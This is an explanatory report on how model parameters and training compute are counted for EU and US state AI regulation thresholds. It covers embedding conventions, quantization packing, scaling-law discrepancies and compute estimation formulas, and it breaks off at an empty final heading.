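# Measuring parameters, training compute and model identity for AI regulation thresholds

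## The rules that use size thresholds and the quantities they measure

Several artificial intelligence laws place extra duties on the developers of the largest models. They usually identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make the model. European Union law also refers in one place to the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Depending on the law, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold must publish safety documents, report serious incidents to a public authority, test the model for dangerous abilities or submit to an outside audit. A developer whose model is just under the threshold may have far fewer duties. Because developers do the counting themselves, the counting rules matter about as much as the threshold.

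### Parameters, tokens and operations

A neural network, the type of program behind current language models, converts an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Many of the numbers it multiplies and adds are parameters, also called weights. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them until the outputs become useful. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

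A language model handles text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In a training run, the software compares the network's prediction of the next token with the real one, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved it. For a large model, the software repeats this over trillions of tokens. The main run, called pre-training, uses a large, broad dataset and gives the model its general abilities. Further training usually follows, such as fine-tuning on examples of a particular task, or reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the software rewards the better ones.

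Each addition or multiplication counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP ("floating-point" refers to the way a chip stores numbers with a fractional part). People often confuse FLOP, which is an amount of work, with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the compute used in training to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

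The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) assume, for one image model, a chip with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second that achieves half of that peak in practice. One such chip would need about 21 years to perform 10^23 operations and about 2,100 years to perform 10^25. Developers finish in weeks or months because they run thousands of chips in parallel.

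A model with more parameters needs more operations for each token, and these operations are repeated for every token in training. Training compute therefore grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Legislators mostly care about what a model can do and what harm it could cause, but both are hard to write into a statute. The European Commission considered it unfeasible to list precisely the tasks that make a model general-purpose, and settled on compute as an imperfect proxy that providers can estimate fairly easily. It also favored compute because it combines model size and data size into one number, so a single threshold covers both.

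Compute thresholds are appealing in large part because regulators can apply them before a model exists. A developer cannot test a model at that stage, but it has to reserve chips and money before a big run begins. Recital 112 of the EU AI Act (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) relies on this, stating that providers know from their planning whether a model will meet the threshold. The duty to notify the Commission can therefore arise before training ends.

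Training compute is also linked to performance. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, in which a model's error on text it has not seen falls smoothly as compute rises together with parameters and data. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before performance jumped at around 2×10^22 FLOP. Compute is therefore a fair guide to which models deserve a closer look, though it poorly predicts what a particular model will be able to do.

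A high compute threshold also spares universities and small companies, because a training run near the frontier costs millions of dollars and usually needs specialised hardware. Developers can't get the benefit of 10^26 operations of training without paying for them, and the chips, electricity and invoices leave traces, but developers could still understate the total on a form. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complain that the most demanding EU duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use. Compute is verifiable in principle, but regulators can't yet count on being able to verify it.

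The main objection to compute thresholds is that better algorithms achieve the same performance with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold corresponds to more capable models over time. According to older estimates cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the gain is equivalent to doubling the available compute every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a model that once took 10^25 operations could be matched with about 6×10^23, far below the European threshold. The article proposes using the threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, with a procedure for updating it. The thresholds also leave out the operations spent on answering users after release, which for a popular model can exceed the training total by orders of magnitude.

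### The thresholds in December 2026

The first government threshold of this kind was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which defined "dual-use foundation models" partly as having at least tens of billions of parameters. Until officials set a more refined test, the order's reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

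State laws still use the figure of 10^26. California adopted it in 2025, and New York followed in 2026 with New York State Senate bill S. 8828, which repeats California's definition almost word for word. Illinois's governor signed a third such law in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled substantially on the other two, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the scope of all three very similar. These descriptions suggest that Illinois uses the same threshold.

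| Rule | Measured quantity and line | What crossing the line triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, recital 98 | "at least a billion of parameters", plus training on a large amount of data | An indication that the model is general-purpose; no separate duty | Unchanged |
| The Commission's guidelines | Training compute "greater than 10^23 FLOP", plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | The Commission treats the model as general-purpose. The provider owes technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content | Published July 2025; not binding |
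| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training", above 10^25 floating-point operations | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, model evaluation with adversarial testing, mitigation of systemic risks, serious-incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | A transparency report at release and incident reports within 15 days. Above $500 million in annual revenue, also a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
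| New York, RAISE Act | The same words as California | Much the same duties, with incident reports within 72 hours. Above $500 million, also a disclosure statement filed with the state | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | "Frontier models", presumably with the same 10^26 line | Transparency and incident reports. Above $500 million, also a safety framework and third-party audits | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

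The American laws use both an operation count and a revenue threshold. A company of any size that trains a model above 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over the model that injures someone. Developers have heavier duties if their revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) confirms the same revenue threshold for Illinois. Only Illinois also requires outside audits, starting in 2028 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In New York and Illinois, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A business that only uses or hosts someone else's model is not a frontier developer in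 New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

European penalties are higher. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that refusing a request for information can itself be fined. Crossing 10^25 also brings more documentation duties for developers of free and open-source models, because the AI Act exempts these models from some of those duties only until they count as having systemic risk.

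### Two European tests for a general-purpose model

The lower European threshold has two versions. Recital 98 points to a billion parameters, which the Commission translated into 10^23 FLOP after looking at widely used models of roughly that size. Some of the anonymous examples on the Commission's own list meet one version but not the other.

"Model A" has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens, using about 7.5×10^22 FLOP. Its parameter count is nearly four times the recital's threshold, but its training compute falls below the Commission's. "Model C" has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, using about 1.3×10^23 FLOP, so it fails the parameter test and passes the compute test. These results don't come from measurement errors, because a small model trained on many tokens can take more compute than a larger one trained on fewer.

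The threshold also depended on which models the Commission used as examples. In its public consultation, the Commission had proposed a different value based on a list that included several models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. It then dropped those models because academic groups and other non-commercial bodies had trained them purely for research, and it judged them unrepresentative of what the AI Act should cover.

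The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as an indicative threshold. A system trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is outside the category, even though it produces text. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can exceptionally qualify if it does a wide range of tasks well. The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the AI Act, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

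### Contesting the presumption, and designation below the line

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider can contest this when it notifies the European Commission, but it must supply the evidence, such as benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. Safety measures do not strengthen the provider's argument, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks that the provider must keep assessing. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end, though the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

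The Commission reads "most advanced" as a standard that rises with every new generation of models, but the threshold stays at 10^25 until someone changes it. A provider slightly above the threshold should therefore find it easier to rebut the presumption as time passes. The Commission has indicated that it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as one with systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact under the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The provider can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. A wrong count near the European threshold can therefore be corrected, at least in principle. California and New York define a frontier model by the operation count alone, with no comparable way to argue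 that a model should be excluded or to include one that falls below the threshold.

### Whether the 2026 amendments changed the numbers

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the compute threshold. The text from the Council of the European Union (2026) amends nothing between Articles 50 and 56, where the articles on systemic risk are. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law as of 30 July, still has 10^25 in Article 51(2), and none of the eleven changes listed on the information page *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) concerns a compute threshold. When the Commission proposed the package, Euronews (2025) quoted the technology lobby group CCIA complaining of a missed chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold".

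The Commission can also change the figure without a new law, through a delegated act, a measure that EU legislation empowers it to adopt on specified points. Article 51(3) obliges it to do so when technical progress makes a change necessary. As of December 2026, the Commission appears not to have adopted such an act on the thresholds or revised the July 2025 guidelines. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The statute directs it to prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify.

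### Unclear definitions and inaccurate measurements

When a developer compares its total with a threshold, it may be unclear which operations belong in the total, or the definition may be clear but the developer's figure inaccurate. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines addresses these problems separately. One part covers what to include, and another covers how to estimate it, allowing an error of up to 30% of the reported figure.

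Suppose a developer uses 8×10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1.5×10^24 for reinforcement learning, and 2×10^24 to generate private training text with an existing model. Researchers who estimate training compute typically count only the final pre-training run, so their total would be 8×10^24, below the European threshold. Adding reinforcement learning brings the total to 9.5×10^24, still below the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer must also count the operations that generated the private text, which brings the total to 1.15×10^25, above the threshold. The largest total is 44% above the smallest, a wider gap than the error the Commission tolerates. More accurate measurement would not close this gap, because the totals count different operations.

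Now suppose everyone agrees on what to include and the developer reports 9×10^24. With an error of 30% either way, the true total could be anywhere from 6.3×10^24 to 1.17×10^25. Better logging of what the chips did would help narrow that range, but a sharper definition would not.

The statutes define training compute in different levels of detail. The California and New York laws count the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. They do not mention synthetic data, meaning text or other material generated by a model. Recital 111 of the AI Act lists generating such data among the activities that enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. The American laws count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, while Article 51(2) refers only to floating-point operations, which could matter for a developer who trains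 with integer arithmetic. The phrase "its training" also leaves unclear which model is meant when a company builds one model from another.

Common methods could reduce both problems. Article 53(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission set measurement and calculation methods for the technical documentation that providers keep. European standards bodies could also write a technical standard, but according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission had not asked them for any standard on general-purpose models as of October 2026.

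## Counting a model's parameters

Recital 98 of the AI Act refers to "at least a billion of parameters" without explaining how to count them. This hardly matters for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, because any sensible count is far above one billion. For a model near one billion, whether it reaches the threshold can depend on which weights are included, and even on the file format. The count also affects larger models indirectly, because developers often estimate training compute with a formula that includes the number of parameters.

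### Where the number comes from

Someone can find a model's size by calculating it from the architecture, relying on the developer's statement, or counting the numbers in the published file. The calculation is fairly simple for Llama 2 7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. It has 32 layers, each with seven large matrices (rectangular grids of weights) that together contain about 202 million weights, so the layers contain 6.48 billion. Before the first layer, a table converts each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary into a row of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, another table of the same size converts that layer's output into a score for every possible next token. The two tables add 0.26 billion weights. A few hundred thousand other weights bring the total to 6,738,415,616.

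Meta rounds this up to 7 billion in the model's name. Its Llama 3.2 1B has 1.24 billion parameters, so a model's name is a poor guide to which side of a nearby parameter threshold it falls on.

Public models usually come as files that begin with a list of every matrix and its dimensions. A program can multiply each matrix's dimensions and add up the results. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, shows such a total on a model's page. The uploader can also declare a total in an optional field in the file. NeuroBench's *Parameter Count*, part of the documentation for a set of benchmarks, defines the count as the number that a particular software command returns. This definition is easy to apply, but the result depends on what the software classifies as a parameter.

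### Embedding tables and shared weights

The table at the input, called the embedding table, adds to the parameter count but almost nothing to the computation, because the model only looks up one row for each token and does no multiplication. The model multiplies by the whole output table, called the output head, for every token it processes in training. Some developers use a single table for both to save space, and anyone counting parameters then has to decide whether to include it once, twice or not at all.

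Llama 3.2 1B has a shared table of this kind. The table holds 2,048 weights for each of the 128,256 tokens in the model's vocabulary, or 263 million in total, about a fifth of the model. Counting the table once gives 1.24 billion parameters, counting it twice gives 1.50 billion, and leaving it out gives 0.97 billion, which is below the figure in recital 98. Leaving it out is a recognised convention. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, for a widely used library of model software, describes a counting function with one option to exclude embeddings and another to count only weights that training can still change.

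Some models also reuse weights between layers. Google's ALBERT-large, from 2019, applies the same layer weights 24 times and has 18 million parameters. BERT-large, an earlier Google model with as many layers of the same width, has 334 million. Both models pass every token through 24 layers, so they do a similar amount of arithmetic. The standard estimate of operations in Hugging Face's library relies on the parameter count, so Hugging Face tells programmers to replace it for models like ALBERT. A developer could reuse weights to get under a parameter threshold with about the same amount of computation, although ALBERT-large performed somewhat worse than BERT-large.

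### Extra modules, adapters and "effective" sizes

The published files can contain more than the model that people normally run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gives the size of its DeepSeek-V3 as 671 billion parameters, but the files on Hugging Face hold 685 billion. The extra 14 billion belong to a module that predicts one token further ahead. DeepSeek used it to improve training, and it can also speed up the model's answers, but the main model works without it. The module's files include copies of the main model's embedding table and output head, so a counter who includes the module and drops the duplicates gets a total between 671 and 685 billion. (DeepSeek-V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, which leads to a separate choice between total and active parameters.)

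Adapters are small sets of weights that a developer trains on top of an existing model while leaving its original weights unchanged. In Hugging Face's documentation for PEFT, a library for making adapters, one adapter for Llama 3.2 1B has 524,288 weights and brings the total to 1,236,338,688. With LoRA, a common technique, the developer can later add the adapter's values into the existing matrices, which returns the total to its original value without changing the adapted model's behavior. Hugging Face also warns that PEFT and the Transformers library can report different numbers of trainable parameters, because the Transformers function counts only the underlying model, which for some techniques doesn't contain the new weights. These differences are tiny compared with the whole model. Reporting only the trainable weights would cause a larger error, since they make up 0.04% of the total in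 this example.

Google advertises its Gemma 3n models, released in 2025 for phones and laptops, by an "effective" number of parameters. The E2B and E4B versions have effective sizes of about 2 and 4 billion but contain about 5 and 8 billion parameters. Google gets E2B's effective size of 1.91 billion by assuming that the device skips the parts for images and sound and keeps a large group of embedding tables outside the processor's fast memory. App developers can use the effective size to judge how much fast memory the model needs. It is a poor guide to how many weights Google trained, and it excludes embedding tables that the model still uses when it generates text.

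Both Gemma 3n models exceed one billion parameters, whether one counts total or effective parameters. A model with 2.5 billion total parameters and the same proportions would have an effective size just under one billion. Recital 98 refers to parameters without qualification, so a provider would struggle to rely on the effective figure.

### How packing makes a model look smaller

Developers commonly publish each weight as a 16-bit number. To fit a model on a smaller machine, they or others can quantize it, often to 4 bits per weight. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software replaces each weight with one of 16 levels. It also stores a scaling factor for each group of weights, which it later uses to approximate the original values. Quantization makes the weights less precise but doesn't change how many there are.

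Common programming libraries have lacked a 4-bit number type, so the software packs several weights into one larger number. Suppose two neighbouring weights have levels 9 and 5, which are 1001 and 0101 in binary. Side by side they form 10010101, which is stored as the 8-bit number 149. When the model runs, the software splits 149 back into 9 and 5 and applies the scaling factor. A 32-bit number has room for eight such weights. A program that counts stored numbers will therefore count half as many numbers as there are packed weights if they are stored in 8-bit numbers, and an eighth as many if they are stored in 32-bit numbers.

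This has confused many people who work with models. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Number of parameters reduced after loading in 4bit*, several users asked why half the parameters had disappeared, until a reply credited to marcsun13 explained the packing. In *Parameter Count & Shape Discrepancies in 4-bit vs. Higher bit LLM models*, a user noticed that a matrix of 2,560 by 2,560 weights in Microsoft's phi-2 had become a column of 3,276,800 numbers, exactly half as many. In *Llama2 model parameters count is half*, another user counted about 6.7 billion parameters in Llama 2 13B and asked whether the model had changed. Packing would account for that figure, since half of the 12.69 billion layer weights plus the 0.33 billion unpacked weights in the tables is 6.67 billion.

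Doubling the total slightly overstates the count because the embedding table keeps its full size when the software packs the layers, as a participant in *Less Trainable Parameters after quantization* pointed out about Mistral 7B. For Llama 2 13B, doubling would give 13.3 billion instead of the correct 13.0 billion.

The gap is wider with GPTQ, a quantization method whose files usually pack eight 4-bit weights into each 32-bit number. For Llama 2 7B, with one scaling factor per 128 weights, the calculated contents of the file are as follows.

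| Part of the file | Weights in the model | Numbers in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Layer matrices, packed eight to one | 6,476.0 million | 809.5 million |
| Embedding table and output head, unpacked | 262.1 million | 262.1 million |
| Scaling factors and offsets for the groups | none | 56.9 million |
| Small leftover weights and index numbers | 0.3 million | 1.4 million |
| Total | 6,738.4 million | 1,129.9 million |

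A program that counts stored numbers would thus report 1.13 billion parameters. Hugging Face displayed that size for *llama-7b-GPTQ-test*, a 4-bit Llama 7B uploaded by ybelkada (the first Llama and Llama 2 have the same dimensions at this size). The file size provides another check. With four bytes for each packed number and two for most of the others, the file should take up 3.89 gigabytes. TheBloke's *Llama 2 7B Chat GPTQ* lists a file with these settings at 3.90 gigabytes.

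TheBloke also offers a more accurate version with one scaling factor for every 32 weights. The extra factors raise the stored total to about 1.30 billion, so a setting that only affects rounding makes the same model look 15% larger.

Catalogues can spread the error. PromptLayer's *wizardLM-7B-GPTQ* lists a 7-billion-parameter model as having 1.13 billion parameters, while PromptLayer's *Llama-2-7B-GPTQ* correctly lists a similarly compressed model at 7 billion.

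With the vocabulary and settings in the table, any model with fewer than about 5.7 billion parameters would appear to fall below the EU's one-billion mark. Llama 3.2 1B has more than one billion parameters but appears at 682 million in PromptLayer's *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-gptqmodel-4bit-vortex-v2.5*. That number is consistent with a file that stores the shared embedding table twice. With a single copy, the file would hold only about 419 million numbers. Quantization doesn't reduce the number of weights the original developer trained, though whether a quantized copy counts as a new model is a separate legal question.

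The Transformers and PEFT libraries now correct for the most common packed format. For a 4-bit matrix, their counting functions multiply the number of stored values by two for each byte that a value occupies, so an 8-bit value counts as two weights and a 32-bit value as eight. They do not adjust the count for unpacked matrices. For programs that read model files directly, the *Huggingface.js documentation* lists the settings needed for such a correction, including the number of bits and which parts of the model remain unpacked.

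Counting software that doesn't correct for packing can be further off than a simple count of the numbers in the file. GPTQ software often registers its packed matrices as "buffers", a category for stored numbers that training doesn't adjust. The command in NeuroBench's definition skips buffers, so it would return about 0.26 billion parameters for such a copy of Llama 2 7B, little more than the two unpacked tables contain.

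### The Kaplan–Chinchilla discrepancy

Counting conventions have also misled researchers about how large to make their models. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the best number of parameters grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73. In 2022, the Chinchilla study, named after its model, by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found an exponent of 0.50.

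Under Kaplan's law, a developer with ten times as much compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as many tokens. Under Chinchilla's law, the developer would increase both by a factor of 3.2. Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. If Chinchilla's law is right, those models had too many parameters for their training data.

Kaplan's team had left embeddings out of its counts, and Hoffmann's had included them. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace much of the disagreement to this choice, combined with the small size of Kaplan's models. An embedding table grows in proportion to a model's width, while the other weights grow roughly with the cube of the width if the model keeps its shape. Pearce and Song therefore relate the total N_T to the number of non-embedding parameters N by

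N_T = N + ωN^(1/3),

and get ω ≈ 47,491 from the sizes of the Chinchilla models. On this formula, embeddings make up half of a model with about 10 million other parameters, but only about 5% of one with a billion. (Llama 3.2 1B has a far larger share because its vocabulary is four times that of the Chinchilla models.) Leaving them out shrinks small models much more than large ones, so the best model size seems to rise faster with compute than it does.

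To test the explanation, Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from Chinchilla's formula for 20 models in Kaplan's size range. Refitting the exponent without embeddings gave 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They then trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. In the same training runs, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings. Embeddings make up most of the parameters in such small models, so the effect would be much weaker in large ones.

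In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) attribute less of the gap to counting. They analysed more than 900 training runs of models with 5 to 901 million parameters. When they reproduced Kaplan's method, they got exponents of 0.84 and 0.86 on two datasets. Kaplan's team had also ignored the output head, which understated the computation per token by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Including the head lowered the exponent to about 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, the opening phase of training in which weight adjustments gradually get bigger, lowered it to 0.60, and better training settings for each model size brought it to between 0.50 and 0.52.

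Counting thus explains roughly two-fifths to half of the gap in these experiments. But Porian and colleagues started from Kaplan's unadjusted exponent of 0.88, while Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73, which Kaplan's team had already corrected for one of the training settings. Both teams found that changing the counting had a large effect, and both rejected the explanation from Hoffmann's team, who had attributed the gap to how training reduces the size of its adjustments over time.

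Researchers still don't all count parameters the same way. Pearce and Song recommend counting all of them, which is easy to state and check. Porian and colleagues include the output head but leave out the input embedding table, so their count follows the computation more closely.

The two equations also still differ after a recount. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted both to models with a single ratio of tokens to parameters and tested them on other ratios. Kaplan's equation did worse, with an average R² of 0.50 against 0.78 for Chinchilla's, where 1 is a perfect fit. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that combines elements of both equations.

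### Why the Commission preferred compute, and where parameters still count

The European Commission preferred compute partly because it also reflects the amount of training data, which can differ enormously between models of the same size. The match between a billion parameters and 10^23 FLOP therefore depends on current training practice. Chinchilla's results suggest about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, training a billion-parameter model takes only 1.2×10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the Commission's threshold. The developer of the Commission's Model C used 60,000 tokens per parameter. Developers now train small models for much longer than Chinchilla's rule suggests, partly because small models are cheaper to run. The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as typical at the time of writing, and the figure could change if training practices change.

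Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a developer who cuts training compute to avoid regulation will generally end up with a less capable, and so less risky, model. Parameter counts give weaker protection, since a developer can make up for a smaller model by training it longer. Heim and Koessler acknowledge, though, that training compute has no standard measurement method either.

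One of the Commission's two methods for estimating compute uses the parameter count. For some large language models, the guidelines let providers multiply six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. The main text specifies the total number of parameters, but a footnote describes the result as "non-embedding compute", and the guidelines cite Kaplan's paper, which left embeddings out.

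Leaving out the embedding table is enough to move Model C below the threshold. With all 600 million parameters, the formula gives 1.3×10^23 FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which matches Model C in size and training tokens, has 440 million parameters outside its embedding table, which give 9.5×10^22 FLOP. The total is the better choice in this case because Qwen3-0.6B also uses the embedding table as its output head, where it does multiply by those parameters.

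Packing can cause a similar error when an outsider, such as a regulator or researcher, estimates training compute from public files. Meta trained Llama 2 13B on 2 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 1.6×10^23 FLOP. Someone who took the parameter count from a 4-bit copy, as the forum user apparently did, would get 8×10^22 and place the model below the Commission's threshold.

EU law also uses parameter counts directly. The number of parameters is the first of the Annex XIII criteria for designating a model below the 10^25 threshold. Annexes XI and XII also require providers to state the number in their technical documentation and in the information they give to companies that build on the model. None of these annexes prescribes a way to count, so the provider of a model like Llama 3.2 1B could report 0.97, 1.24 or 1.50 billion parameters and defend any of these figures.

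## Counting training operations

The AI Act sets its thresholds in floating-point operations, so providers have to work out how many they used. The European Commission describes two ways to estimate the total in the annex to its guidelines. A provider can calculate it from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. The two results should be close if the records are good and both calculations use the same conventions, but they differ by a factor of ten for one model on the Commission's list.

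### The formula from parameters and tokens

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying inputs by matrices of weights. A matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs contains 16.8 million weights. To process one token, the software multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, or 33.6 million for the whole matrix. The forward pass, which computes a prediction from the input, therefore takes about 2P operations per token for a model with P parameters.

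In the backward pass, the software works out how each weight contributed to the error in the prediction. This requires two more multiplications at every matrix, each as large as the one in the forward pass. One shows how the error depends on the matrix's inputs, which the software needs for correcting earlier layers, and the other shows how it depends on the weights. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, write out all three multiplications because they choose a number format for each. The backward pass thus costs 4P per token and the full pass 6P. For D training tokens, training compute is

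C ≈ 6PD.

D, the number of training tokens, counts a token each time the model trains on it. The developer of the Commission's Model G trained it on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. Using only the 61 billion distinct tokens would give 9.5×10^20 FLOP instead of about 1.5×10^23.

The formula leaves out many small operations, such as rescaling the numbers between layers, and the weight updates, which happen once per batch of tokens rather than once per token. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, accepts shortcuts that together change the total by less than 5%. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the choice of P affects the total far more.

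### Long contexts, frozen weights and reused weights

Some of the arithmetic in a language model involves no weights. The attention part of the network compares each token with earlier ones and blends in information from them. 6PD does not count this work, which grows with the length of the context, the text that the model processes together.

A layer of width d (the number of values that represent a token between layers) typically has about 12d² weights, which use 24d² operations per token in the forward pass. With a context of n tokens, a token has n/2 earlier tokens on average, and comparing it with them and blending their values takes about 2dn operations. Attention therefore increases the total by a fraction of about n/(12d).

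Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 4% to the simple formula's count at a context of 8,192 tokens and about 67% at 131,072. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre (the JRC study), estimated the model's training compute at 3.8×10^25 FLOP with the simple formula and 4.06×10^25 with a detailed calculation. The difference is small because only about 5% of the training used the long contexts, and it matches the increase of about 7% that the fraction above predicts for that mixture.

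Context length affects the count more in narrower models. For Llama 3.2 1B, which has a width of 2,048, attention adds about a fifth to the total at 8,192 tokens and more than triples it at 131,072. Analysts also count attention differently. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the research group's database of models, uses formulas that assume each token attends to the full context length rather than half of it on average, which doubles the operations added for attention.

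The Commission restricts 6PD to "large" models, which a footnote defines as those whose parameter count is well above a twelfth of the context length in tokens. That test excludes almost nothing, since a model with a billion parameters would pass it even with a context of hundreds of millions of tokens. The Commission probably meant the model's width rather than its parameter count. Kaplan's 2020 paper, which the Commission cites, compares the width with a twelfth of the context, as does the fraction n/12d. If the test uses width, Llama 3.1 405B passes easily with a context of 8,192 tokens, a twelfth of which is 683, but barely with 131,072, a twelfth of which is 10,923.

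The formula also fails when a developer freezes part of a model, leaving those weights unchanged while training others. The software still runs the frozen weights forward and usually passes the error back through them, but it doesn't calculate how to adjust them. Each frozen weight then takes four operations per token instead of six, and the total becomes (4P + 2T)D, where T is the number of trainable weights. If all the frozen layers come before the trainable ones, the software doesn't need to pass the error back through them, so each frozen weight takes only two operations per token. For the small Llama 3.2 1B adapter, which has 524,288 trainable weights, entering only those weights in 6PD would understate the computation by a factor of about 1,600.

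The JRC study gives the same formula but calls the trainable weights "active parameters". It uses that term elsewhere for the weights that a mixture-of-experts model applies to a token, so a provider could easily apply the formula to the wrong kind of model.

Reused weights cause the opposite problem, because each one is used in more operations than the formula assumes. For ALBERT-large, the Google model that applies the same layer weights 24 times, 6PD understates the number of operations by a factor of about 17. Image networks reuse weights even more. A filter that slides over 224 by 224 positions in an image applies each of its weights 50,176 times.

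### The formula from chips and hours

The Commission's other formula is

C = N·L·H·U.

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran, in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. If the chips are of different types, H is the average of their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type.

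Epoch AI uses ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model, as an example. OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of V100 chip use, and a V100 has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. With an assumed utilisation of 30%, the estimate is 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125×10^12 FLOP per second × 0.3 = 8.1×10^21 FLOP.

The provider knows N and L from its records and H from the chip's data sheet, so an outside estimate depends mostly on U. Chips run well below their peak because moving data takes time and some calculations must wait for others to finish. The JRC study reports values of U from 20% to 60% for language models, and Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% for large runs. In *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other models.

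The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in both of its worked examples. One is Model B, an image generator whose developer reported 200,000 hours on A100 chips. At 50%, the total is 1.08×10^23 FLOP, just above the threshold for a general-purpose model. At the 40% that Sevilla and colleagues recommend, the total is 8.6×10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The total stays below the threshold at any utilisation under 46%.

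A developer can measure utilisation instead of guessing it, but the usual measure, model FLOP utilisation, normally relies on the first formula. It is the number of operations the model needs, normally 6PD, divided by the number the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. Multiplying it by N, L and H then returns 6PD, so a regulator can't use the second estimate to check the first. An independent check needs a utilisation figure from counters on the chips or from comparable training runs.

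### Multiply-adds, recomputation and peak speeds

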